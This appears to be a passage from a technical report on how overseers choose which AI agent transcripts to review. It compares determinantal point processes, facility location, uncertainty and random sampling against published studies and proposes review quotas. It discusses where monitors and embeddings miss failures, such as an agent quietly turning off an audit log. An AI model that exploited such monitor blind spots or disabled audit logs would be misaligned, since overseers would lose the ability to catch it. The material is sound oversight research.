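In the three-transcript example, the eigenvalues are 7.61, 0.99 and 0.40. The first pattern is roughly what transcripts 1 and 2 have in common, the second is roughly transcript 3, and the third is the difference between 1 and 2. The algorithm draws the first two patterns 69% of the time and then always selects transcript 3 and one of the near-copies. It draws the first and third 28% of the time and then nearly always selects both near-copies.

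Step 1 takes the most computation. For the 10,000 flagged transcripts from the week in the worked example, it needs roughly 10¹² calculations, which a single computer can finish in minutes. For the full pool of a million transcripts, it would need about 10¹⁸ calculations and the same 4-terabyte table that is a problem for facility location.

Bıyık and colleagues describe several ways around this. If each transcript has an embedding of 500 numbers, L has at most 500 eigenvalues above 0, and the computer can compute them from a 500-by-500 matrix instead of the full table. Random projections can shorten longer embeddings while roughly preserving the distances between them. A third method starts with any reasonable set, removes a random transcript, and picks a replacement with probability proportional to the determinant of the resulting set. After enough swaps, the set is distributed almost as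 if it had been drawn directly from the process.

When some items are fixed as already selected, the distribution over the remaining items is also a DPP. A team can therefore treat the outputs it reviewed last week as already selected and draw this week's to differ from them. This method is a poor way to check whether a known failure has come back, because it is unlikely to select outputs similar to those already reviewed.

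### The single most probable set

A random draw can be unlucky and pick, for example, both near-copies. The alternative is to look for the set of size k with the largest determinant. This problem is NP-hard, so no known practical method always finds that set in large pools.

The greedy algorithm works here too, by adding whichever transcript gives the largest determinant, but its guarantee is much weaker than the 63% for facility location. The logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, but it isn't monotone. In the example, adding transcript 2 to transcript 1 lowers the determinant from 4 to 3.04.

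Suppose the mixed session has quality 1.1 and the pure testing and documentation sessions each have quality 1. The greedy method picks the mixed session first and ends with a determinant of 0.77, while the two pure sessions would give 1. Such losses multiply as more transcripts are chosen. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that, when choosing k items, the greedy method's worst-case shortfall grows like k raised to some multiple of k. The paper's own slower method, which first solves a version of the problem that allows fractions of items, stays within a factor of eᵏ of the best determinant. For ten transcripts, that factor is about 22,000. This is only a factor of e per transcript, but it is still a weak guarantee.

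On small random problems with 200 points, the slower method did at least as well as the greedy method in 93% of runs with three picks and 97% with twenty. The method in *Near-Optimal MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (Gillenwater, Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) also beat greedy methods on synthetic and real data. Bıyık and colleagues still used the greedy method in their main experiments because it is much faster.

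### Outliers and common behaviour

The ten transcripts from the facility location example (six in group A, three in B, and C alone) show how the two approaches differ. With the same similarities and a quality of 1 for all ten, a set with one transcript from each group has a determinant of 0.972. A set with two from one group and one from another has a determinant of 0.188, and a set with three from one group has a determinant of 0.028.

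| Method | C read, with two readings | C read, with three readings | All groups read, with three readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| k-DPP draw | 30% | 63% | 53% |
| Facility location | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Facility location covers common behaviour better. It always includes A and B, whereas the k-DPP uses at least two of its three readings on the same group 47% of the time. But the k-DPP can select the outlier even when the budget is too small for facility location to reach it.

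That chance can be small in a large pool. Suppose a million transcripts consist of 300 groups of 3,300 and 10,000 one-offs, with a similarity of 0.9 between transcripts in the same group and 0 otherwise. If overseers can read 200 transcripts, facility location would select no one-offs, a random sample would include two on average, and a k-DPP draw would include about four. The k-DPP draw still favours common behaviour because so many of the possible sets contain transcripts from the large groups.

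The most probable set lacks this safeguard. If the groups had a similarity of 0.1 to each other and the one-offs stayed at 0, at least 199 of its 200 transcripts would be one-offs. K-centre has the same weakness. Zhan and colleagues guard against outliers by adding a separate measure of how well each item represents the pool, although they base that measure on k-centre. A simpler remedy is to lower the quality scores of obviously broken transcripts, such as corrupted logs.

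### Known chances of selection

A computer can use the eigenvectors and eigenvalues to calculate each transcript's inclusion probability in a k-DPP draw. In the three-transcript example, the probabilities are 64% for each near-copy and 72% for transcript 3. For a draw of three from the pool of ten, they are 23% for each transcript in A, 34% for each in B and 63% for C.

These numbers matter because a varied selection is not representative. If only C is bad, the true share of bad transcripts is 10%, but the share among the three that reviewers read would average 21%. A team that knows C was almost three times as likely to be selected as a transcript from A can correct for this when it estimates failure rates. A deterministic selection, such as facility location or the most probable set, doesn't allow this correction because it gives every transcript a probability of either 0 or 1. The swapping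 method allows an approximate correction, since its probabilities only approximate those of the DPP.

### Batches of preference queries

The early experiments had aims other than oversight. In 2011 Kulesza and Taskar tested whether determinants match people's sense of redundancy. They showed people five images from a search and two candidates, and asked which candidate was less similar to the five. The k-DPP chose the candidate that gave the larger determinant when added to the five. Maximal marginal relevance, a standard alternative, chose the candidate whose closest match among the five was less similar. With the best single similarity measure, the k-DPP matched people's choices 56% to 58% of the time, depending on the kind of image, and maximal marginal relevance did so about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

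When both methods learned a mix of 55 similarity measures, agreement rose to 60–65% for the k-DPP and 57–61% for the rival method. For pictures of cars, giving the k-DPP the better similarity measure raised agreement more than switching from the rival method to the k-DPP had.

Bıyık and colleagues studied a problem closer to review, in which people's answers take effort to collect and arrive in batches. A robot has to learn what a person wants by showing two possible movements and asking which is better. It can use each answer to choose the next question, but this is slow. Choosing ten questions at once is faster, but the ten most informative ones may be nearly identical.

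In the 2019 work, Bıyık and colleagues measured a question's quality by the information they expected from its answer, then searched greedily for the most probable set of ten questions. They compared this with four other ways of choosing a batch on four simulated tasks: a simple moving system, a robot arm reaching for an object, a robot tossing an object into a basket, and a car driving. After 30 questions, the DPP method's estimate was significantly closer to the true preferences than every other method's on every task, except for a tie with one method on the moving system.

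They also tested the method on six classification datasets, choosing 150 items to label in batches of 15. They used the classifier's uncertainty as the measure of quality. A third of each batch came from a second DPP that ignored uncertainty, in case the classifier was confidently wrong about a whole region of the data. The method was among the best on four of the datasets and competitive on the other two.

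The 2024 study was larger. It kept the arm, tossing and driving tasks and added a lunar lander and a swimming robot. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 questions for each task, shortlisted the 200 most informative, and chose batches of ten from those. Averaged over the tasks, the methods ranked as follows:

1. The DPP method.
2. Successive elimination, which repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the less informative one.
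3. Simulated annealing, a general search method, applied to the information from the whole batch.
4. Clustering the questions on the outer edge of the shortlist and taking the most central one from each cluster.
5. Clustering the whole shortlist in the same way.
6. Taking the ten most informative questions.

The DPP method was significantly better than all the others on every task except the lunar lander, where successive elimination performed best. All the batch methods took roughly three to four seconds per question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for designing questions one at a time.

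The top-ten method came last, which is probably the most useful result for oversight because risk ranking and uncertainty sampling select items the same way. Successive elimination came second, which is also encouraging because it is easy to implement and needs no determinants. But the evidence for DPPs comes from simulated users who always answered truthfully and had preferences over only a few hand-picked features. The study with ten real people used successive elimination. Also, every question on the shortlist was already informative, whereas almost all the transcripts in a pool are harmless, so selecting for variety alone will mostly give reviewers a varied set of harmless transcripts.

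### Uses with language models

By 2025, researchers were using DPPs for many tasks in building language models. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) lists their use in choosing examples for prompts, data to annotate, and training data. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) uses a determinant to measure how varied a model's responses are, and *Script* (2025) uses k-DPPs to discard redundant input in models that handle both images and text.

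DPPs do not always improve much on simpler methods. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), a reference set of questions chosen by a greedy k-DPP search worked only slightly better than one drawn uniformly at random. A team considering a DPP should therefore compare it with a random sample of the same size before taking on the extra work.

The closest parallel to selecting transcripts is a method in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which generates a pool of outputs and uses a DPP to select from it. On web text, searching for the most probable set gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than the alternatives. Random draws did worse than ordinary clustering at intermediate levels of variety, so a team that needs inclusion probabilities may have to give up some performance. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the method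 increased variety but didn't otherwise improve the trade-off.

On a dataset of requests with several valid interpretations, the pools contained at most 42% of those interpretations on average, and the method recovered just over half of the ones in the pools. No selection method could have recovered the rest, because they were missing from the pools, as the fourth Anthropic incident was.

The embedding again determined what counted as different. As a simple check, the paper suggests editing a text in one way that matters for the task and seeing whether the embedding separates the two versions. For oversight, a team could take a harmless transcript and add a single command that turns off an audit log. If the similarity between the two versions stays at 0.99, the DPP will treat them as near-copies and hardly ever select both.

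## What experiments show when the methods are compared

Random selection needs no monitor, embeddings or tuning, so another method is worth using only if it does better when reviewers read the same number of outputs. Researchers have run this comparison on several tasks that resemble transcript review. Most of the gains over random selection are modest, and they depend heavily on what the researchers measured.

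### Judging models and automated judges

Developers of translation systems pay people to score translations, and want to find the best system without having every text scored. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) compared ways of choosing which texts to score. They took nine language pairs from a 2023 translation competition that already had human scores, and used each method to select between 5% and 50% of the texts. They then checked how closely the ranking of systems on the selected texts matched the ranking on all of them.

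| Texts selected | Ranking accuracy | Data needed to match random | Error in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.6% | 100% | 0.008 |
| Systems' translations differ most | 93.0% | 77% | 0.036 |
| Automated scores vary most between systems | 93.0% | 81% | 0.046 |
| Automated scores best match the overall ranking | 93.4% | 71% | 0.031 |
| Automated scores are lowest | 92.6% | 85% | 0.055 |

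The method in the second row, which Zouhar and colleagues call "diversity", rates each text separately. Texts that different systems translated differently are rated higher, because identical translations can't show which system is better. The method doesn't measure coverage of the pool. To use it in oversight, a team would have to give several models the same task and read the cases where they behaved differently.

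The study also tested selecting for real coverage by grouping the texts by their embeddings and taking the most central text from each group. This gave an accuracy of 92.3%, about half the gain of the diversity method. Grouping by the translations instead gave 91.8%. Also weighting each selected text by the size of its group lowered accuracy to 89.3%, well below random, which suggests that a verdict on one transcript may not hold for its whole group. Choosing the texts on which an automated scorer was least certain gave 91.1%, slightly below random.

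Random selection gave the most accurate estimates of the average score. The other methods in the table had errors about four to seven times as large, because they favour unusual or difficult texts. If every system does worse on those texts, the ranking can still be right even when the averages are wrong. A team could therefore use such a method to check whether a new model behaves worse than the old one, but not to estimate how often either misbehaves.

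Difficult texts also tend to take longer to score. When Zouhar and colleagues compared the methods at the same estimated reading time instead of the same number of texts, random selection reached 93.9% and the other methods reached between 94.4% and 94.8%.

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, studied how to check an automated judge against people, much as a team would check a monitor against its reviewers. Their method has three steps:

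1. Have several other models score every item, and measure how well the judge agrees with them.
2. Draw 20 random sets of the size that people can label.
3. Give people the set on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement on the whole pool.

The experiments used 5 to 50 human labels in 75 combinations of judge, dataset and quality being rated. On average, the selection method estimated the judge's reliability with 18.7% less error than random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to match random selection's accuracy. These two figures are consistent. A random sample's error shrinks with the square root of its size, so reducing that error by 18.7% would take about 1.5 times as many labels, which is about the ratio implied by the 32.5% saving.

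The gain is less dependable for a team that runs the check only once. When errors were averaged over 40 trials, Metric Match had a smaller error than random selection in 83.8% of cases, but it had a smaller error in only 53.8% of single trials. That share was about 59% with five labels and about half with 50.

Metric Match resembles random selection with an added check more than it resembles coverage, and the check would help little when harm is rare. At the worked week's 0.05% base rate, a random set of 50 transcripts has a 2.5% chance of containing a bad one. Most sets would therefore give no information about whether the monitor catches bad transcripts, however well they matched the pool in other ways.

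### Training models

Selecting examples for training more closely resembles using reviewers' verdicts to improve a monitor. In *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose 20,000, 30,000 or 45,000 prompts from a pool of 99,000 and trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on those prompts and their answers. They tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model is old, but the study compares several of the methods described earlier.

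| Method | MMLU: 20,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 | BBH: 20,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.3 | 44.9 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Facility location, tuned similarity | 45.1 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 38.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Facility location, cosine similarity | 43.8 | 45.9 | 47.0 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.5 |
| k-centre | 43.8 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| Uncertainty (mean entropy) | 43.9 | 45.4 | 46.5 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 40.0 |

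Facility location with a tuned similarity measure beat random selection in five of the six columns. With 45,000 prompts, it did about as well as random selection with 90,000, which scored 47.8 on MMLU and 40.5 on BBH. The study's claim to save half the labelling cost is based on this comparison.

In Bhatt and colleagues' experiments, the four uncertainty methods had mixed results against random selection. Across the two tests and three budgets, they scored higher in 14 of 24 comparisons, often by margins that could be noise. Entropy, for example, was 1.3 points ahead on BBH with 20,000 prompts and 1.2 points behind with 30,000. Bhatt and colleagues draw a more negative conclusion, that most of the uncertainty methods did not improve on random selection, probably because they picked many similar prompts. Combining one of the uncertainty methods with facility location gave results between those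 of the two methods alone.

The two facility location rows differ only in how they turn embeddings into similarities. The better one uses exp(−d²/γ), where d is the distance between two embeddings. A smaller γ makes similarity fall faster with distance. To find a suitable γ, Bhatt and colleagues ran the greedy algorithm and tracked the gain from each pick. With γ = 10, the gains almost vanished within the first 1,000 picks, so most of the remaining picks would have been nearly arbitrary. With values from 0.001 to 0.01, the gains stayed fairly steady up to 45,000 picks. A review team can run the same check on its own pool before anyone reads a transcript.

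Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, later replaced embeddings with task categories that the datasets already contained. They argue that embeddings often fail to capture what kind of task a prompt sets, and that methods based on them are slow and need careful tuning. Their method gives each category a minimum number of labels, such as five, then divides the rest in inverse proportion to the model's average confidence on each category. A category with half the confidence of another therefore gets twice as many of the remaining labels. Within each category, the method picks prompts at random.

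Arabelly and colleagues report that this method performed at least as well as the best existing methods on two datasets, while cutting labelling costs by up to 80%. It also beat training on the complete dataset, scoring 4% higher on MMLU. The equivalent categories for a review team might be the type of agent or the tools it can use. But one of the datasets had 1,691 tasks, and five readings for each would come to 8,455, so a team that can do only 200 would need much broader categories.

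Both studies measure how much a selection improves a model's average performance. A training set can raise that average without including any rare failures, so the studies are better evidence about training a monitor on common cases than about finding the harms it misses.

### Uncertain comparisons in batches

Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection most clearly in a study of automated judges that compare texts in pairs. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, Fathullah and Gales (2025) used language models to rank 1,056 stories and measured how well the rankings matched human ratings. There are 1,114,080 possible comparisons, counting both orders of each pair, so they used at most 1% of them, chosen in batches of 100 or 400.

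The established method, which picks the comparisons expected to reduce uncertainty most, did much worse than random selection. Fathullah and Gales attribute this to a lack of variety within each batch. When the judge has rarely compared a story, every pair containing it is uncertain, so a batch may well consist largely of comparisons between the same few stories. Smaller batches helped, which fits this explanation.

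The same method had worked reasonably well when it chose one comparison at a time. With 16 summaries of an article and 240 possible comparisons, it needed at most about 35% of the comparisons to reach 90% of the performance of the full set. This supports rescoring the pool after every few verdicts. It also agrees with the DPP experiments on preference questions, in which taking the ten most informative questions at once performed worst.

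The result doesn't count against every use of uncertainty. Fathullah and Gales also tried picking the pairs whose order was most likely to be wrong:

score = (variance of the difference between the two texts' scores) / (estimated difference)²

This method held up far better in large batches. It favours pairs that are both uncertain and nearly tied, where another comparison could change the ranking. The equivalent in oversight would be to label transcripts near the monitor's flagging threshold. No people judged pairs in this experiment, so it also doesn't show how well the methods would work with tired or inconsistent reviewers.

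### Useful agent transcripts

*Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) studies a task closer to a reviewer's ordinary work. The researchers, from the cloud company DigitalOcean, searched agent transcripts for signs such as a user rephrasing a request, a failed tool call, or an agent repeating the same action. Simple rules detect these signs, so the method needs no language model to read the transcripts.

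The transcripts came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail requests from simulated users. The researchers selected 100 transcripts by these signals, 100 at random, and 100 from those with at least ten user messages. Three people labelled all 300 without knowing which method had selected each one. A transcript counted as informative if at least two labellers thought it gave a developer enough evidence for a plausible idea about how to improve the agent.

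| Selection | Informative: all | Among failed tasks | Among successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| At least ten user messages | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| Signals | 82% | 96% | 67% |

Signals clearly beat random selection, but their overall lead over the simple length rule could be due to chance (p = 0.23). The length rule did well partly because 70% of the transcripts it selected were failures, compared with 37% of the random ones. Ayyad and colleagues cite earlier work that also linked longer and more variable agent transcripts to failure.

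The last column matters more for oversight because an agent can reach the right result while breaking a policy, and a team that reads only failed tasks will miss it. When Chen and colleagues adjusted all three samples to the same mix of failures and successes, signals still came first, at 78%, compared with 63% for the length rule and 54% for random selection.

"Informative" is a much weaker standard than "harmful", though. It includes inefficient tool use, awkward conversation and even examples of good work. The labellers agreed only moderately about which transcripts were informative, and the share each labeller said yes to ranged from 57% to 74%. Signals turned up much the same mix of tool-use and conversation problems as random selection did, so the study shows that they find useful transcripts more often, but not that they find new failure modes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that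 a transcript that reads smoothly but is factually wrong will not trigger the signals. An agent that quietly turns off an audit log might not trigger them either.

### Failures that a first test missed

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tried to predict which prompts would produce unsafe replies after a first test had found none. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a few safe replies are weak evidence that the prompt is safe. If a prompt has probability p of producing an unsafe reply, the chance of seeing none in N replies is (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, that chance is 95% for five replies and 22% for 150.

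In one experiment, researchers gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to two small open models. They collected five replies to each prompt, trained a classifier on the results, and ranked the prompts that had produced no unsafe reply. They then used a separate run of 150 replies per prompt to see which of those prompts could produce an unsafe one.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
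| Unsafe replies, with 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, with 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a hidden failure | 790 of 4,923 | 214 of 5,610 |
| Hidden failures in the top 10% of the ranking | 25.4% | 18.7% |

A random 10% of the prompts would contain about 10% of the hidden failures. The ranking found roughly two and a half times that many for Qwen and almost twice that many for Gemma. Sampling five replies per prompt gave almost exactly the same overall failure rate as sampling 150, but it missed about half the prompts that could make Qwen fail.

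Much simpler rankings came close to the trained classifier. Sorting prompts by their similarity to those already known to fail found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random selection for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma. A review team could do the same by reading the transcripts most similar to each bad one it confirms. This should help the team find more failures of a known kind, but it gives no reason to expect that they will find new kinds.

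An automated judge decided which replies were unsafe. One of the researchers checked 200 replies and found that about one in five of those the judge had labelled unsafe were acceptable. Since one unsafe label among 150 is enough for a prompt to count as a failure, some of the hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater also ranked prompts for further automated testing, rather than finished transcripts for people to read.

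### Why random selection is hard to beat

A random sample already covers common behaviour well. If overseers read 200 outputs chosen at random, the chance of missing a behaviour found in 5% of the pool is about one in 28,000, and the chance of missing one found in 1% is 13%. More elaborate methods can therefore improve much on random sampling only for rarer behaviour.

Random selection also doesn't depend on a proxy, such as a monitor's score or an embedding, that could be wrong. When Zouhar and colleagues had a greedy algorithm select texts using the real human scores, its ranking accuracy reached as high as 97.9%. With scores from one of the best automated metrics instead, the same algorithm reached only about 92%, barely better than random. Selections based on older metrics that count matching strings of text did no better than random or did worse. A better algorithm can't close that gap,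 because the human scores aren't available until people have read the texts.

The error from random sampling shrinks as the sample grows, but a biased selection can keep the same error however many items people read. Zouhar and colleagues point out that if the automated metric used for selection misses one system's mistakes on a certain kind of text, people may never see those texts.

### When coverage helps most

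Evidence is mixed for the common recommendation to select for coverage when the review budget is small. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, facility location's advantage was smallest at the smallest budget, where it did slightly worse than random selection on one of the two tests. That budget was still a fifth of the pool, so the result is weak evidence about reading 200 transcripts out of a million. Metric Match helped most with very few labels, but it doesn't select for coverage.

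A simple calculation suggests that the number and sizes of the groups in the pool matter more than the budget alone. Suppose a pool consists of 200 equally large groups of similar transcripts, and a coverage method can recognise them perfectly:

| Readings | Groups seen with random selection | Groups seen with perfect coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 200 | 127 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 200 |

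Coverage helps most when the number of readings is close to the number of groups. With 20 readings, a random sample rarely repeats a group, so coverage adds almost nothing, and with 1,000, a random sample already includes nearly every group.

This changes when many outputs in the pool are redundant. If one group makes up 90% of the pool and the other 199 share the rest equally, 20 random readings will include only about three groups, while 20 readings with perfect coverage will still include 20. Agent traffic may often look like this, since an automated job can produce thousands of nearly identical transcripts. In such a pool, coverage is valuable even when overseers can read only a few transcripts.

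All of this assumes that the groups are the right ones, which is the condition the experiments support most clearly. On MMLU with 20,000 prompts, changing the similarity measure alone moved facility location from behind random selection to ahead of it. Arabelly and colleagues found that categories people had already assigned worked at least as well as embeddings. A team with good metadata should probably first try spreading the outputs it reads across the categories in that metadata.

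### Rare, severe misbehaviour

None of the studies discussed here compares how well coverage, uncertainty, risk signals and random selection find rare, severe misbehaviour when each has the same human review budget. The study of hidden failures comes closest, but its targets were much more common than those in the worked week, and it counted mild and severe failures equally. Half the answers were wrong in Park and colleagues' main test of review value, so that experiment didn't test the search for rare failures either.

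The size of the gains is also hard to carry over, because a higher base rate leaves less room for improvement.

| Pool | Share worth finding | Largest possible gain over random | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts (Chen and colleagues) | 54% | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Hidden failures, Qwen (Broadwater and Broadwater) | 16% | 6.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Hidden failures, Gemma (Broadwater and Broadwater) | 3.8% | 10 times | 1.9 times |
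| The worked week | 0.05% | 2,000 times | 80 times, reading random flags |

The gains for hidden failures depend on testing the top 10% of prompts further. In the worked example, a method that found 2.5 times as many bad transcripts as random selection would still find only about one a month, while reading randomly chosen flagged transcripts would find eight a week. For harms that a monitor can recognise, using its score is therefore likely to matter far more than choosing varied transcripts.

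That comparison doesn't help with the 100 bad transcripts that the monitor misses. Sampling for coverage might find some of them, but the experiments give no estimate of how many. A guide for practitioners, hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, warns that classifiers favour the kinds of problems they can already detect, and recommends including some random transcripts in every batch.

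A direct test would need a large pool of realistic transcripts in which researchers had already identified nearly all the bad ones. Each method would select 200 transcripts, and the researchers would count the bad ones and the distinct failure modes among them, reporting severe cases separately. Repeating the selection would take little effort, but it would be hard to establish which transcripts were bad without relying on the monitors being compared.

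## Dividing a weekly review budget among the methods

No method was best in all of those experiments, and the methods serve different purposes. A team that can read 200 outputs a week therefore has to decide how much of that budget to give each purpose. It can combine several purposes into one score and select outputs once by that score, or it can give each method its own quota.

### Risk weights in facility location

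Ordinary facility location treats every transcript in the pool as equally important to represent. A team can instead give each transcript i a weight wᵢ, such as its risk score:

f(S) = Σ_{i ∈ V} wᵢ × max_{j ∈ S} s(i, j).

The greedy algorithm keeps its 63% guarantee as long as no weight is negative. In the pool of ten transcripts (six in group A, three in B, and C alone), the algorithm picked C last when it used the unweighted score. Suppose the monitor finds C suspicious, so the team gives it a weight of 5 and leaves the others at 1.

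| Gain from adding | Nothing selected yet | After A | After A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transcript from A | 6.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A transcript from B | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 5.9 | 4.5 | – |

After the first pick from A, C gains 5 × (1 − 0.1) = 4.5 and B gains 2.5. A reviewer with time for two transcripts now reads A and C instead of A and B.

Weights also help within a group. Without them, all six transcripts in A tie. If the suspicious transcript were one of the six, weighting it would give it a score of 9.9 as a first pick, compared with 9.5 for its neighbours, so reviewers would be certain to read it.

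The weight is hard to interpret because its effect on the ranking depends on the sizes of the groups. With these group sizes, C ranks third at weights below about 2.8, second between about 2.8 and 5.4, and first above that. In a pool of a million transcripts, a one-off transcript would need about 2,900 times the weight of an ordinary one to rank above a group of 3,300.

Risk weights also bring back the problem of missing harmful transcripts that the monitor confidently rates as safe, because these transcripts get weights close to zero. Giving every transcript a minimum weight helps, just as a minimum quality score does in a DPP.

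*Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) uses the same formula with uncertainty as the weight. If all the weights are equal, the score is ordinary coverage. If the similarity measure is so strict that each item resembles only itself, the greedy algorithm picks the most uncertain items. The method starts near coverage, when the model has learned too little for its uncertainty to be informative, and moves towards choosing the most uncertain items as people label more.

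On several image datasets, it matched or beat coverage alone and uncertainty alone at nearly all budgets. But with fixed settings, it did worse than coverage at small budgets and worse than uncertainty at large ones. A team that never adjusts its weights could get a joint score that works worse than either of its parts.

### Looking for more of a known failure

A team that already has examples of a failure can select transcripts that resemble them. Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues do this with submodular mutual information in *SIMILAR* (2021), a method for choosing which images to label. If Q is a set of known failures and f is a coverage score,

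I(S; Q) = f(S) + f(Q) − f(S ∪ Q).

This measures the coverage that S and Q have in common. With facility location as f, it becomes a score called FLVMI:

Σ_{i ∈ V} min( max_{j ∈ S} s(i, j), max_{j ∈ Q} s(i, j) ).

A variant called FLQMI leaves out the rest of the pool and compares only the selected transcripts with the known failures:

Σ_{i ∈ Q} max_{j ∈ S} s(i, j) + Σ_{i ∈ S} max_{j ∈ Q} s(i, j).

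Suppose the team knows of two failures from earlier weeks. One has a similarity of 0.9 to the transcripts in B, the other has a similarity of 0.9 to those in C, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to everything else in the pool.

| Gain from adding | FLVMI: first pick | After B | After B and C | FLQMI: first pick | After B | After B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transcript from A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
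| A transcript from B | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.8 | 0.8 | – | 1.9 | 1.7 | – |

Both scores select C and one transcript from B before anything from A, although A is the largest group. FLVMI then gives every remaining transcript a gain of 0, which Kaushal and colleagues call saturation, while FLQMI selects the other two transcripts in B. FLVMI therefore suits a quick check on whether each known failure still occurs, and FLQMI suits a search for as many cases as possible. FLQMI also takes much less computation. With 20 known failures and a million transcripts, it needs 20 million similarities, while FLVMI needs a trillion.

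Kothawade and colleagues tested these scores on image datasets with some classes made rare. In CIFAR-10, they made five of the ten classes ten times rarer than the rest, supplied 25 examples of the rare classes, and selected 125 images to label in each round. Across three datasets, the mutual information scores improved accuracy on the rare classes by about 10% to 18% compared with standard diversity methods. A score that rewarded only resemblance to the examples did less well than FLQMI, and adding a diversity term didn't fix this.

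Rare images still made up about 9% of the CIFAR-10 pool, roughly 180 times the base rate in the worked example's week. The similarities were also calculated by treating the model's best guess at each image's label as certain. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) points out that this biases the scores. If a monitor guessed "safe" for a harmful transcript, that transcript could look unlike the known failures.

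The same framework can steer reviewers away from what they have already read. If P is the set of earlier readings, the score f(S ∪ P) − f(P) measures only the coverage that S adds to P. When Kothawade and colleagues copied a fifth of a pool ten times, selecting by this score improved accuracy by about 3% to 5% over the other methods in later rounds.

### Four quotas for the worked week

Quotas are common in fraud detection. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which investigators follow up 100 alerts a day. A chosen number of these can go to exploration, and the rest go to the riskiest transactions. Carcillo and colleagues argue that choosing every case at random would be impractical in a real fraud system, because it would catch too little fraud in the meantime.

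A reasonable split of the worked week's 200 readings is 80 by review value, 30 by uncertainty, 30 by coverage and 60 at random. The yields below assume that another monitor rechecks the 10,000 flags and keeps 80% of the bad transcripts and 10% of the harmless ones. That leaves 320 bad and 960 harmless, so one in four is bad. The yields also assume that one in ten of the most uncertain flags is bad, which is only a guess.

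| Quota | Readings | Source | Expected bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review value | 80 | Flags that pass the recheck | 20 |
| Uncertainty | 30 | Flags on which the monitors disagree most | 3 |
| Coverage | 30 | All flags | 1.2, if the picks are as likely to be bad as the average flag |
| Random | 60 | The whole pool | 0.03 |

The total is about 24. If the team chose all 200 readings by review value, it would find about 50, so this split gives up roughly half of the immediate catches. In return, the uncertainty quota provides labels for improving the monitor, and the coverage quota gives reviewers a chance to find unfamiliar failures.

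Suppose a failure mode makes up 1% of the flags, or 100 transcripts, but never scores highly enough for the review-value quota. Thirty random readings would miss it 74% of the time (0.99³⁰), and finding it with 95% probability would take about 300. Thirty coverage readings are certain to include it only if the features distinguish it from other flags and fewer than 30 groups of flags are larger.

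The random slice will turn up a bad transcript only about once every 33 weeks. It is useful because it provides evidence about the transcripts nobody flagged, and because a model can't easily predict which transcripts it will include.

The team should draw the random slice first, so that the other quotas don't alter its inclusion probabilities, then fill the review-value and uncertainty quotas. It should fill the coverage quota last, treating the groups in all the transcripts already selected as covered, so that these readings go to other groups. If a transcript qualifies under two quotas, it counts toward the earlier one, and the team takes the next choice for the later one.

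The team could also draw the 80 review-value transcripts at random, in proportion to risk, instead of taking the top 80. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends this for insurance claims, because always investigating the most suspicious ones can cause a model to misjudge which claims are fraudulent. Under the same assumptions, 80 proportional draws from all the flags would find about 16 bad transcripts instead of 20. Reviewers would spend about 16 of the 80 readings on flags that the recheck had dismissed, where they could discover its mistakes.

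Quotas also affect the reviewers. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023), which describes a study where analysts labelled suspicious emails, notes that people can find it frustrating to label cases the algorithm is uncertain about, because those cases are often hard for people too. That study and its follow-up, *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024), gave analysts mostly anomalies, with a few uncertain and random cases in each round, partly because finding many anomalies might keep analysts motivated. A review team can get some of the same benefit by shuffling the cases from its four quotas into one queue.

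### A comparison from tax audits

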